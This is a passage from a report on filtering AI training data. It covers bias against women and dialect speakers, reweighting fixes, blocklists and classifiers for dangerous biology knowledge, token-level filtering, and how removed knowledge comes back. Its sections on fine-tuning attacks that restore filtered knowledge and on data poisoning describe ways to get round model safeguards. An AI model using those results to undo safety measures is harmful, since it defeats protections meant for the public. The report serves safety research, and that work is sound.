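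| Filter | Share of all mentions removed | Women among the removed | Women among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.6% | 33% | 21.2% |
| Hatebase list | 0.5% | 27% | 21.4% |
| Perspective | 0.1% | 24% | 21.5% |
| FastText | 0.4% | 44% | 21.4% |
| profanity-check | 0.3% | 51% | 21.4% |
| Quality (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 18% | 22.1% |
| Quality (OpenWebText) | 41.9% | 17% | 24.7% |

The defender is right on this measure. Women account for about half of what profanity-check removed, yet their share of the corpus hardly changed. The classifiers also removed fewer mentions of women than Shutterstock's list did. In an average sample, FastText removed about 200 mentions of Western women and the list removed about 930. The scarcity of women in web text before filtering is a far bigger problem than the classifiers' effect on it. The quality filters had the largest effect, and it was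 in women's favour.

The test understated the damage word lists can do, because it checked the text around each name sentence by sentence, while C4's developers removed a whole page for a single match. A classifier would also do more damage if developers discarded every page with one flagged sentence.

The defence is weaker for groups whose text is rare to begin with, such as AAE speakers. The people in the benchmark, by contrast, were well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, and there are plenty of other sentences about them. Suppose a corpus of a million documents includes 1,000 in AAE, and a classifier removes 4,000 documents in all. One of Davidson's classifiers called 18% of Black-aligned tweets abusive. If the classifier in this example removes AAE documents at that rate, it removes 180 of them. Those are fewer than one in twenty of the removed documents, so a developer who reads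 a random sample of 100 removals would expect to find only four or five. Web pages contain less swearing than tweets, so the real rate may be much lower, but a developer has to test the filter on AAE text directly to find out.

Few developers test their classifiers on different dialects of English before using them. Stranisci and Hardmeier name Dolma as a notable exception, because its developers did this with their toxicity classifier. Yet that FastText classifier removed mentions of Western women at three times the rate for Western men. A check across dialects would not have revealed this, since sentences about women can be in any dialect, so developers need a separate test for each group they want to protect.

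### How OpenAI restored a balance that its filter had upset

In 2022 OpenAI found a similar bias in an image filter and repaired much of it. Its image generator, DALL·E 2, learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, and OpenAI wanted to remove the violent and sexual ones before training. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how OpenAI's engineers trained classifiers to find these pictures and set the thresholds to favour recall. They reasoned that they could teach a model more later, but that making it forget something would be much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the pictures, and most of those removed broke none of OpenAI's rules.

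The engineers then trained two smaller models, one on the filtered pictures and one on everything. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew men almost exclusively. To see why, the engineers counted words in the captions and found that filtering had made "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" only 6% less. They suspected that the original pictures showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

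OpenAI gave more weight to some of the remaining pictures rather than bring back the removed ones, which would have defeated the purpose of the filter. In its example, a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Two-thirds of the remaining pictures are cats, so a model trained on them will draw too many cats. If each dog counts twice during training, the two are balanced again.

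Nobody can sort hundreds of millions of pictures into categories like this by hand, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, drawing equally from both. The weight of each remaining picture is

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

In the example, dogs are 1/2 of the unfiltered dataset and 1/3 of the filtered one. A picture of a dog therefore has a 60% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset, and its weight is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Cats are 1/2 of the unfiltered dataset and 2/3 of the filtered one, so their weight is 0.75. Each dog counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the even split between them.

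This second classifier has to be fairly crude. If it learned exactly which pictures the filter removes, every surviving picture would get the same weight, and the weighting would have no effect. OpenAI used a simple classifier that could recognise broad categories, such as pictures of women, but could not predict which individual pictures the filter would reject.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values, and the model's pictures were much closer to those of the unfiltered model. The word count is a fairly independent check because the weights were based on the pictures, while the words were counted in the captions. Reweighting corrected only the bias that the filter had added, so the model still tended to show chief executives as men, as the unfiltered model had.

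Reweighting works when enough good examples of the affected group survive. Millions of ordinary pictures of women were left, and to offset losses of 14% for women and 6% for men, each picture of a woman needs only about 9% more weight than a picture of a man. Reweighting would be much riskier for AAE in C4, where many pages labelled AAE were only search terms and rappers' names. Extra weight would train a model more heavily on those pages without restoring the conversations that the word list had removed.

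The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that for its next image generator, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the categories it cared about most, such as graphic sexual images and hateful symbols. This left more images to train on and reduced the bias against women, though the card gives no figures. In an early trial, the people in DALL·E 3's images were mostly young, white and female, and OpenAI began rewriting users' prompts to make the people shown more varied.

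## What do filters for dangerous knowledge remove by mistake?

OpenAI could narrow its image filters because most people can tell at a glance whether a picture is violent, but hardly anyone can tell whether a virology paper would help somebody make a weapon. Some developers avoid this problem because their data comes already labeled. Evo 2 was trained on genomes, but not those of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Web pages have no such labels, so a filter has to classify them by their words.

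The best-documented filter of this kind is the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published in August 2025. They wanted to be able to publish their results, so they targeted proxy knowledge, meaning relatively harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. They took it from WMDP, a public test of dual-use knowledge, whose creators had picked out 24,453 research papers containing proxy knowledge about biology and another 66,360 on biology in general.

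### A blocklist that a language model wrote

O'Brien and colleagues gave 15,231 of the proxy papers to Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and told it to pick out scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. They then asked Llama whether each term, on its own, related to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers were in proxy papers. The final list had 6,178 terms, about fifteen times as many as Shutterstock's.

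A random sample of 100 terms includes elvitegravir, a drug that treats HIV, along with "immunosuppressive therapies", "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics". The 40% rule lets such terms in because it only separates the proxy papers, many of which are about viruses, from the rest of biology. An HIV drug will turn up in papers about viruses, but that doesn't make a page about the drug dangerous. The team had also told Llama to leave out "covid", "coronavirus" and "pandemic" because they are now everyday words, but the plural "coronaviruses" still got onto the list.

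The filter acted only on documents with at least two listed terms, whereas C4's filter removed a page for a single word. This protects short pages that mention one term in passing, but long documents are still more likely to trigger the filter. If a harmless text contains a listed term once in every 10,000 words on average, scattered at random, the chance of finding at least two is about 0.1% in a 500-word page, 9% in a 5,000-word article, and 59% in a 20,000-word report.

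The team could delete the flagged documents or pass them to a classifier for a closer check. It trained the classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled ones were research papers, so the team had a language model rewrite some as articles, lectures and exams, and added web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier scored long documents in pieces, and the filter removed the whole document if any piece scored above the threshold.

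Training had a main phase of 500 billion tokens, mostly web pages, and a final phase of 50 billion tokens with more science and more practice questions. The team made several versions of the filter, including these:

| Version | What removes a document | Removed in the main phase | Removed in the final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Two listed terms | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak | The same in the main phase; in the final phase, two listed terms and a classifier score above 0.0105 | 8.42% | 4.96% |
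| Two-stage, high threshold | Two listed terms and a classifier score above 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

### How often was the list right?

The team tested the list on a set-aside mixture of proxy papers, other papers and rewritten versions of both. The list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. These scores imply that it flagged more than half of the harmless documents, most of which were about other areas of biology. When the team added web pages to the test, precision fell to 44%.

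Both precision figures are far too high for the web as a whole, because proxy material made up 43% of the documents in one test and 36% in the other, and it is much rarer online. The added web pages were also unusual. The team had collected them from pages the list had already flagged, so the list was bound to be wrong about every harmless one.

A better estimate starts from what the list did to the real corpus. It flagged 8.42% of 410 million documents, or about 35 million. In the precision formula, the bottom of the fraction is the share of all documents removed, which is known here. If a share $p$ of the corpus really contains proxy knowledge and recall is still 98%,

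$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.98\,p}{0.0842}$$

Nobody has measured $p$, so these figures are only illustrative:

| Share of documents with proxy knowledge | Precision of the list | Harmless documents removed for each correct removal |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23% | 3 |
| 1% | 12% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 85 |

Llama's labels for about 75,000 of the flagged web pages suggest which row is closest. Llama labeled 8,538 of those pages, or 11%, as containing proxy knowledge. If those pages were typical, just under 1% of the corpus contained proxy knowledge, and the strong filter removed about 31 million documents that contained none. The team had told Llama to count borderline pages as proxy knowledge, so the true precision may be below 11%. Shutterstock's list probably had higher precision on C4, at least 31%.

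With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would have cleared eight of every nine flagged documents and removed only about 4 million, making this by far the most selective version of the filter. But the team did not include the model trained with this version in its main tests, so the results don't show whether removing so little would have been enough.

### What the classifier still removed

For the weak filter, the team chose a much lower threshold, 0.0105, because it preferred overblocking to missing a target. A document could go if the classifier gave any part of it a score of little more than 1%. O'Brien and colleagues printed two randomly chosen removals from each of six sources in the final phase:

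| Source | Removed documents |
|---|---|
| Research papers | A review of whether infections help cause Crohn's disease; a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients |
| Web pages | A news story on oil prices during the pandemic; a report on why patients reject transplanted lungs |
| Wikipedia | A college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short; combination antibiotics |
| Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site | How to protect commercial software from reverse engineering; the meaning of a term in gene sequencing |
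| Practice tasks | A French translation exercise that mentions drought monitoring; a summary of an article on deadly viruses |
| Science questions with answers | Proteins and prostate cancer; making amoxicillin work against resistant bacteria |

Four of the twelve documents have nothing to do with biology. Most of the others are ordinary medicine, although a few come close to the subjects the team wanted to remove. Twelve documents are too few to estimate an error rate, and the table overrepresents the stranger mistakes, because research papers made up most of what the filter removed. The team did not measure the filter's precision on the training data but acknowledged that the rate of false positives was probably high.

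The classifier may have flagged the basketball and oil stories because they mentioned COVID. The pandemic dominated writing about viruses for several years, so a classifier can easily learn to treat mentions of COVID as a sign of virology, much as Perspective treated "gay" as a sign of abuse. The labelling may have made this worse, because the team instructed Llama to lean towards flagging technical text about COVID. The classifier probably flagged the translation exercise because it contained French, and the classifier was trained only on English text.

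The two filters mostly agreed about research papers and disagreed most about Stack Exchange. The classifier therefore made the biggest difference on pages that merely shared some vocabulary with the target, and helped less with medical research papers that used the same terms for a good reason.

In the weak version, the team partly made up for the losses by replacing removed documents with others that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of science in the training data roughly steady. OpenAI had done something similar for DALL·E 2 by giving more weight to the remaining pictures of women.

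### What did the filter achieve?

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on each version of the data and tested them on WMDP's biology questions, which have four possible answers. Many of these questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without being given the question. It also ran a harder test that presented each answer separately, measured the probability the model assigned to it, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice.

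| Filter | Proxy questions, options shown | Proxy questions, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier in both phases, threshold 0.0105 | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics. The filtered models did about as well on the proxy questions as someone guessing when the answer options were hidden. They beat chance by nine or ten points when the options were shown, perhaps because they could rule out implausible answers. Filtering with the classifier protected almost as well as filtering with the list alone, which suggests that many of the documents the list removed had contributed little to the scores.

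Filtering was also cheap, adding less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

Filtering's biggest advantage is that it is hard to undo. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download. Earlier safeguards, applied after pretraining, typically failed within a few hundred steps (parameter updates) of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the proxy papers. The models' scores improved but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly broke one of the strongest rival safeguards but did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

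Ten thousand steps is a demanding test by the standards of earlier research, but a determined attacker would not find it hard to run that many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, while training a model took more than 15,000 chip-hours. The team thought good data would be harder to get than computing power, since WMDP's datasets and questions had cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien (2026) worried that the paper had "painted a too rosy picture" and that companies were treating filtering as a complete solution for open-weight models. Fine-tuning can still teach a model what the filter removed, and the model can use dangerous text that someone gives it.

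### Would the tests have noticed lost medical knowledge?

The general scores in the table hardly changed, and the paper claims only that the filter did not harm "unrelated capabilities". But the filter's mistakes were mostly in related subjects, such as infectious disease and immunology. Three of the four general tests involve answering questions about everyday physical situations, predicting how a scene continues, and predicting the last word of a passage, so a model could lose its knowledge of how vaccines work without scoring lower on any of them.

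MMLU includes medical subjects, but its average score can hide a drop in them. If a filter lowered a model's scores by ten points in each of four health subjects and nowhere else, the average over all 57 subjects would fall by only about 0.7 points. Ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide a drop that small. The score for guessing the last word of a passage was seven points higher with the weak filter than with none, and removing virology papers is very unlikely to have caused that.

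To separate the filter's effects, the team also made two smaller tests from MMLU. One left out four biology-related subjects, including virology, and the other covered only high-school and college biology. The team kept virology out of both because it overlapped with the knowledge the filter was supposed to remove. That is reasonable for measuring unrelated knowledge, but virology questions would also be the most likely to reveal lost knowledge about HIV or hepatitis.

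Researchers could adapt Kaiser's test of health sites by asking the filtered and unfiltered models ordinary questions about vaccination, HIV treatment and food poisoning, then comparing their scores. *Deep Ignorance* reports no such test, but its models are public, so other researchers could run one.

Some evidence suggests that people would want to keep this sort of text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of filters and of the safety checks on chatbots, readers marked 76 sentences as practical information that a training corpus should keep. One reader objected that removing a sentence would deprive people with a medical condition of information about their health. The filters also made the opposite mistake, letting through an advertisement for cannabis sweets that readers regarded as an invitation to drug use.

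### Anthropic's filter

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, with a wider target that included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It came closer to testing for the loss of harmless knowledge, because Chen and colleagues scored harmless chemistry and biology questions separately. Scores in these subjects fell most when they filtered too aggressively. At the threshold they chose, scores did not fall significantly on these questions or on the more general tests.

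The benefit was also modest. Accuracy on WMDP's questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and guessing would score 25%:

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

The filter removed a third of the model's already small advantage over guessing. The model could lose the same share of its advantage on a harmless subject, so small absolute changes deserve attention there too.

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of finding harmful documents, from matching a list of names to prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's own models. They had no labelled documents, so they used Claude to generate some. The harmless examples were its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP's questions from a version without the usual restrictions. They rated every method except the list of names by its F1 score, which combines precision and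 recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Claude scored 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on the whole corpus.

The ranking did not carry over to training. When the researchers used Claude to double-check what the small model had flagged, the resulting filter did not reduce harmful knowledge at all. They suspected this was because real web pages were too different from the documents Claude had written. The precision figures in *Deep Ignorance* have a similar weakness, since its test documents were also unlike the web.

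Adding the list of names to the small classifier didn't consistently improve it either, although the list was better designed than C4's. It measured how densely the names occurred, so a document was not more likely to be flagged just because it was long. A blocklist can still save computing by selecting which documents a classifier needs to check, as it did for O'Brien's team. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier read every document, so the list added little.

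The researchers also read samples of the flagged text and found that the samples matched what the filter was meant to catch. That is reassuring, but the researchers gave no count, so the filter's precision on real pages is unknown.

### Removing words instead of pages

All these filters keep or delete whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, published in early 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens instead. One of their examples is a page about hydroponic farming that mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in a single sentence. A document filter has to either keep that sentence or delete the whole page, as C4's engineers chose to do with pages containing obscenities.

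Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the knowledge to remove because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth testing but could learn some medicine. Filters for obscene text had been removing medical pages by accident since the 1990s, whereas this filter was meant to remove them. It was supposed to leave biology, a neighbouring subject, alone.

The method has three steps:

1. **Label some examples.** The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They found about 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. A neighbouring token also counted if it activated at least one, so that the label covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".
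2. **Train a cheaper classifier.** Running the autoencoder on a whole corpus would cost too much, so they trained a smaller classifier on its labels. It reads the text on both sides of each token, because "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing.
3. **Hide the medical tokens during training.** In one version, the model sees a medical token but does not learn to predict it. In the other, which the researchers call removal, a placeholder also takes the token's place, so the model never sees it.

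To compare token filtering with deleting whole documents, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters and varied how much each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. They measured loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. For the same loss on medical papers, the target, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology papers, so it did less damage to the neighbouring subject. This was despite the document classifier's higher F1 score, 0.94 compared with 0.89. Even when a document classifier labels a page correctly, deleting the page can remove hundreds of harmless words.

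The most striking result concerns scale. The researchers took the computing $C$ they had used for a filtered model, found its loss $L$ on medical text, and estimated how much computing $C_0(L)$ an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0(L)}$$

For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. By the usual rule that model size and training data should grow together, that unfiltered model would have about 20 million parameters, compared with about 330 million for document filtering. The smallest model in the main experiments had more than 20 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 seems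 to depend on extending a trend line beyond the tested range.

The methods differed less on exam questions. All the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, although token filtering lowered scores more on one set. Both methods left scores on unrelated subjects almost unchanged. Biology scores fell slightly.

Rathi and Radford also asked the models health questions that people commonly type into search engines, a kind of test that the biology filters lacked. The token-filtered models' answers were about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. These bad answers were a sign that the filter worked, but they also show how overblocking could harm someone who needs medical advice, because a model that has lost its knowledge of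 a subject may confidently give a false answer.

### How much precision does token filtering buy?

Token filtering still depends on good labels. When the researchers switched some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Their best classifier already disagreed with the original labels on 11% of tokens. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold, and large models then learn most harmless subjects from the text that remains. But this somewhat reduces performance in everything else, much as Kaiser's strictest setting did.

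An independent comparison suggests the gain in precision may be smaller than it first appears. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of about one billion parameters, again with medicine as the target. They tested document filtering, token filtering and their own method, which deletes medical documents but uses some of them for occasional training steps that make the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how much each method raised the loss on the correct answers to exam questions, compared with no filtering. The last column shows how much medical text it took to bring each model's loss on medical papers back to the unfiltered model's level.

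| Method | Rise in loss, medicine | Rise in loss, biology | Medical tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 100,000 |
| Hiding tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 230,000 |
| Deleting documents, with added suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, token filtering removed more than twice as much medical knowledge as document filtering, but it also did more than twice as much damage to biology. Both methods did about one unit of damage to biology for every three to medicine. This does not contradict Rathi and Radford's results, because they compared the methods at the same medical loss, while Glarou and Jaggi tested only one setting of each. A document filter strict enough to match token filtering's 3.04 units of damage to medicine might have damaged biology more than token filtering did. Still, a developer who switches to token filtering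 and removes more of the target subject should expect to lose more of the neighbouring subject too. Glarou and Jaggi's own method was more selective, with about one unit of damage to biology for every seven to medicine.

The last column is not directly comparable with the 305 million tokens that O'Brien's models withstood, because the two tests measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a model could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered one. A model can probably make much of that improvement by learning the style and vocabulary of medical papers, without learning the facts. O'Brien's team asked questions about particular facts, which take longer to learn. The models also differed in size and subject, so neither figure measures how durable filtering is in general.

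Another limitation of token filtering is that its classifier looks for tokens about a subject, which may not be the tokens that teach a model something dangerous. *Bergson* (2026), which introduces software for tracing a model's abilities to its training data, describes a more direct approach. The software's developers fine-tuned one of O'Brien's filtered models on biology text and estimated how much each token had contributed to the model's score on the proxy questions. Filtering tokens by these estimates raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for filtering tokens at random. If this works on a whole corpus, a developer could keep a page on hepatitis that teaches the model nothing dangerous, even though it uses the same words as a page that does.

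### Can a developer put back what a filter removed?

A library visitor could ask a librarian to switch off the web filter, but no one can switch off a filter that was applied to a model's training data. If a developer discovers that the filter removed thousands of pages on vaccines, the developer has to train the model further on those pages. The more firmly a filter keeps out dangerous knowledge, the more work it may take to restore the harmless knowledge removed with it, unless the developer has much better data than an attacker. Rathi and Radford expect retraining to be affordable for a developer but still expensive for an attacker.

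Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with fixed knowledge. A company that wanted one version for the public and another for vaccine researchers would have to train each separately. Anthropic and AE Studio, a software company, instead tried giving each dual-use subject its own group of artificial neurons. Training on virology text changes only the virology group. The developer can then delete that group from the public version and keep it in the version for trusted users. With four subjects, a single training run produced a model with 16 configurations.

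In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group removed about as much knowledge as filtering and was about as hard to reverse. The tests measured only how well the models predicted text. Anthropic has not used the method in Claude. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes a similar, earlier method and tests it on Wikipedia against two filters, one that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. For the same loss of other knowledge, the method removed more biology than either filter, and it was less affected by wrong labels.

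Keeping the knowledge in a separate group makes a sorting mistake reversible but does not prevent it. If a classifier sends a page on hepatitis to the virology group, the public version of the model loses that page just as it would with a filter. Anthropic also warns that some dual-use abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

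## How does removed material find its way back into a model?

A model can still answer some questions about a subject after a filter has removed thousands of pages on it from the training data. People got past email and social media filters by rewriting their messages. Authors of training text rarely have a reason to do that, though a few may deliberately write text that gets past the filter. The material can also reach the model if the filter misses some pages, if the model infers the missing information from harmless pages, or if a user supplies it after training.

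### Text that the filter missed

Filters miss some text because its writers disguised it for reasons unrelated to AI training. A TikTok user might write "seggs" to avoid TikTok's moderation, but a training filter that looks for "sex" will miss the post too. Readers in a study by Deas and colleagues found many altered spellings like this in C4.

Scientists rarely disguise their words, so filters for dangerous knowledge miss text mainly because it doesn't resemble the examples their developers started from. O'Brien's team based the filter in *Deep Ignorance* mainly on English research papers, and it let through any page with fewer than two listed terms. That included short forum answers with only one such term, and pages in Spanish unless they used names that are the same in both languages. The filter's recall of 98% came from a test on papers and rewritten versions of them, so it could be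 much lower on non-English or informal text.

Developers who filter a corpus for English remove most foreign-language pages, but foreign sentences inside English pages survive. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes the case of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained on English documents in 2019. A few of the documents contained scraps of French, such as a quoted proverb or joke, and researchers could later get basic French out of the model.

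### How much missed text is enough?

Languages also provide the most controlled test of how much a filter can miss and still work. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They let a chosen share of the Spanish stories through, as an imperfect filter would. The models' ability to predict Spanish came back quickly when even a little got through. A filter that caught 99% of the Spanish, missing about 7 million tokens, did noticeably worse than a perfect one.

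The biology filter apparently had more room for error. Going by Llama's labels, just under 1% of the 410 million documents in O'Brien's corpus contained proxy knowledge, so a recall of 98% would have let nearly 80,000 of them through. The filtered models still did little better than guessing when they had to answer without seeing the options. One likely reason for the difference is that every Spanish story repeats the same common words and grammar, while a paper about one virus teaches little about other viruses. The tests also differed. Shilov and colleagues measured how well a model predicted text, while O'Brien's team asked about particular facts.

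It is unclear whether larger models will need better filters. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, the deliberate planting of harmful examples, which found that the number of examples needed to change a model's behaviour stays roughly constant as models grow. Suppose the same is true of text that a filter misses by accident. If $k$ documents are enough to teach a capability and the corpus contains $T$ documents on the subject, the filter needs

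$$\text{recall} > 1 - \frac{k}{T}$$

If a corpus contains 4 million target documents and 1,000 of them are enough to teach the capability, the filter's recall must exceed 99.975%. For a corpus ten times as large with the same share of target documents, it must exceed 99.9975%. If learning depends on the share of target text instead of the number of documents, a filter that is good enough for a small corpus is also good enough for a large one.

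Rathi and Radford suspect that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through a filter, but experiments on text haven't settled this. In their own tests, on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering became more effective as models grew. The largest models in the published text experiments have about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, so the trend could still reverse at larger sizes.

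A developer can make missed text less harmful without finding it, by keeping knowledge of the target subject in its own group of neurons and then deleting them. Shilov and colleagues tested this with Spanish as the target. When they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model saw 144 million tokens of it but learned only as much as an ordinary model would from 965,000, less than 1% of that amount. Unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the neurons that already handled Spanish, so deleting them removed that knowledge too. The effect grew stronger as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but these are all tiny models.

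### Working out what is missing

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested a filter that removed only a third of their model's advantage over guessing on questions about dangerous subjects. The rest could come from pages the filter missed or from pages it was right to keep. Shilov and colleagues saw a simple case of the second explanation on Wikipedia. A model trained without biology articles still learned some biology from articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science, and it predicted biology text less well when they removed those articles too.

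A fact is harder to remove when a model can infer it from the remaining pages, even though none of them states it. Someone who learns how far an unnamed city is from London, Madrid and Rome can work out that it is Paris, although no single distance is enough. Researchers call a similar ability in language models out-of-context reasoning, because the model draws on facts from its training that are not in the prompt.

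*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces this kind of reasoning to a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model on descriptions of Pangolin, an invented chatbot that speaks German. When prompted as Pangolin, the model replied in German. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) tested models on facts that the training examples only implied. In five tasks, fine-tuned models could state the implied fact directly and use it in new situations, without writing out any reasoning. Fine-tuning sometimes worked where putting the examples in the prompt did not. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5.

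Later experiments found more connections of this kind. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts from earlier training to make sense of behaviour they see later. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds and then behaved more generally as if it were living in the nineteenth century. A filter that checked those bird names one by one would have let them all through.

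These experiments show that models can combine clues, but they are weak evidence that a model could rebuild a whole filtered subject. The researchers mostly fine-tuned finished models on small datasets, many built around a single hidden fact. In a pretraining corpus, the clues would be scattered among hundreds of billions of unrelated tokens. O'Brien's models were trained on plenty of ordinary biology and still could not answer the proxy questions without seeing the answer options. They may have been too small to make the connections, though, and the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is a reason to repeat the test on larger models.

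### Unsafe pictures from safe training images

Image models provide stronger evidence that harmless parts can add up to harmful output. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on seven sets of captioned pictures, which differed in size and in how many of the pictures were unsafe. The "unsafe" label covered nudity, violence, hate, self-harm and several other categories. The classifier LlavaGuard had labelled all the pictures, most of which came from other image generators.

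The researchers gave each model 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones meant to elicit unsafe pictures. The table shows the share of generated pictures that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe.

| Training pictures | Unsafe share of training pictures | All prompts | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
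| 8.24 million | 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |

Filtering reduced unsafe output with no measurable effect on picture quality, but the model trained on no pictures labelled unsafe still produced unsafe ones for 18.3% of the adversarial prompts. The original collection was 1.2% unsafe, and removing those pictures cut the rate for adversarial prompts by only a fifth. Friedrich and colleagues report a larger reduction, about 35%, because they compare the filtered model with the one trained on 5% unsafe pictures, a share they reached by adding duplicates. Training on unsafe pictures made little difference with ordinary prompts.

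To test whether the unsafe output came from pictures that LlavaGuard had missed, the researchers added three more classifiers and kept a picture only if all four classified it as safe. This removed another 14.7% of the supposedly safe pictures, but a model trained on the rest still produced unsafe pictures for 13.6% of all prompts. With real photographs and other images from the web, filtered with LlavaGuard alone, the rate rose to 23.1%.

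Another possible source is the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers the image generator can use. The researchers used a ready-made encoder, which had learned from text they had not filtered. Replacing it with an encoder called CLIP gave a rate of 14.7%, and a version of CLIP that other researchers had retrained for safety lowered the rate to 9.6%. So the encoder matters, but it doesn't explain everything, since the rate did not fall when the researchers removed the part of the encoder's output most associated with unsafe content.

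That leaves combination as the most likely explanation for much of the remainder. A model trained on ordinary pictures of people, kitchen knives and red paint has been trained on the parts of a violent scene. The results by category fit this explanation. Models produced more nudity and sexual content when their training pictures contained more of it, presumably because a model has to be trained on pictures of naked bodies to draw them well. The amount of hateful and self-harm imagery they produced did not clearly depend on the training data. This is still an argument by elimination, since nobody traced an unsafe picture back to the safe ones behind it. The size of the remainder also depends on which classifier is used, because the four classifiers' rates for the filtered model ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%.

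*No Safe Dose* also provides evidence on whether the number or the share of missed items matters. Two of the training sets contained the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, one among 7.94 million pictures and the other among 1 million. The model trained on the smaller set produced more unsafe output, 26.2% compared with 20.6%. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so the unsafe pictures came up about eight times as often in the smaller set. To separate share from repetition, the researchers trained another model for twice as long on a set that was 0.6% unsafe, and its rate of unsafe output barely changed, from 18.4% to 18.8%. For these image models the share mattered, which favours developers with large collections. The poisoning research found that the number mattered instead, perhaps because a planted example is written to teach one specific behaviour.

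### Passages supplied after training

A user can also put removed material in the prompt. O'Brien's team tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers that the filter was meant to remove. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions, which were meant to be hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone with the abstract. The filtered and unfiltered models both did well with the abstract in the prompt, so filtering the facts out of the training data did not stop the models from using them when the prompt supplied them.

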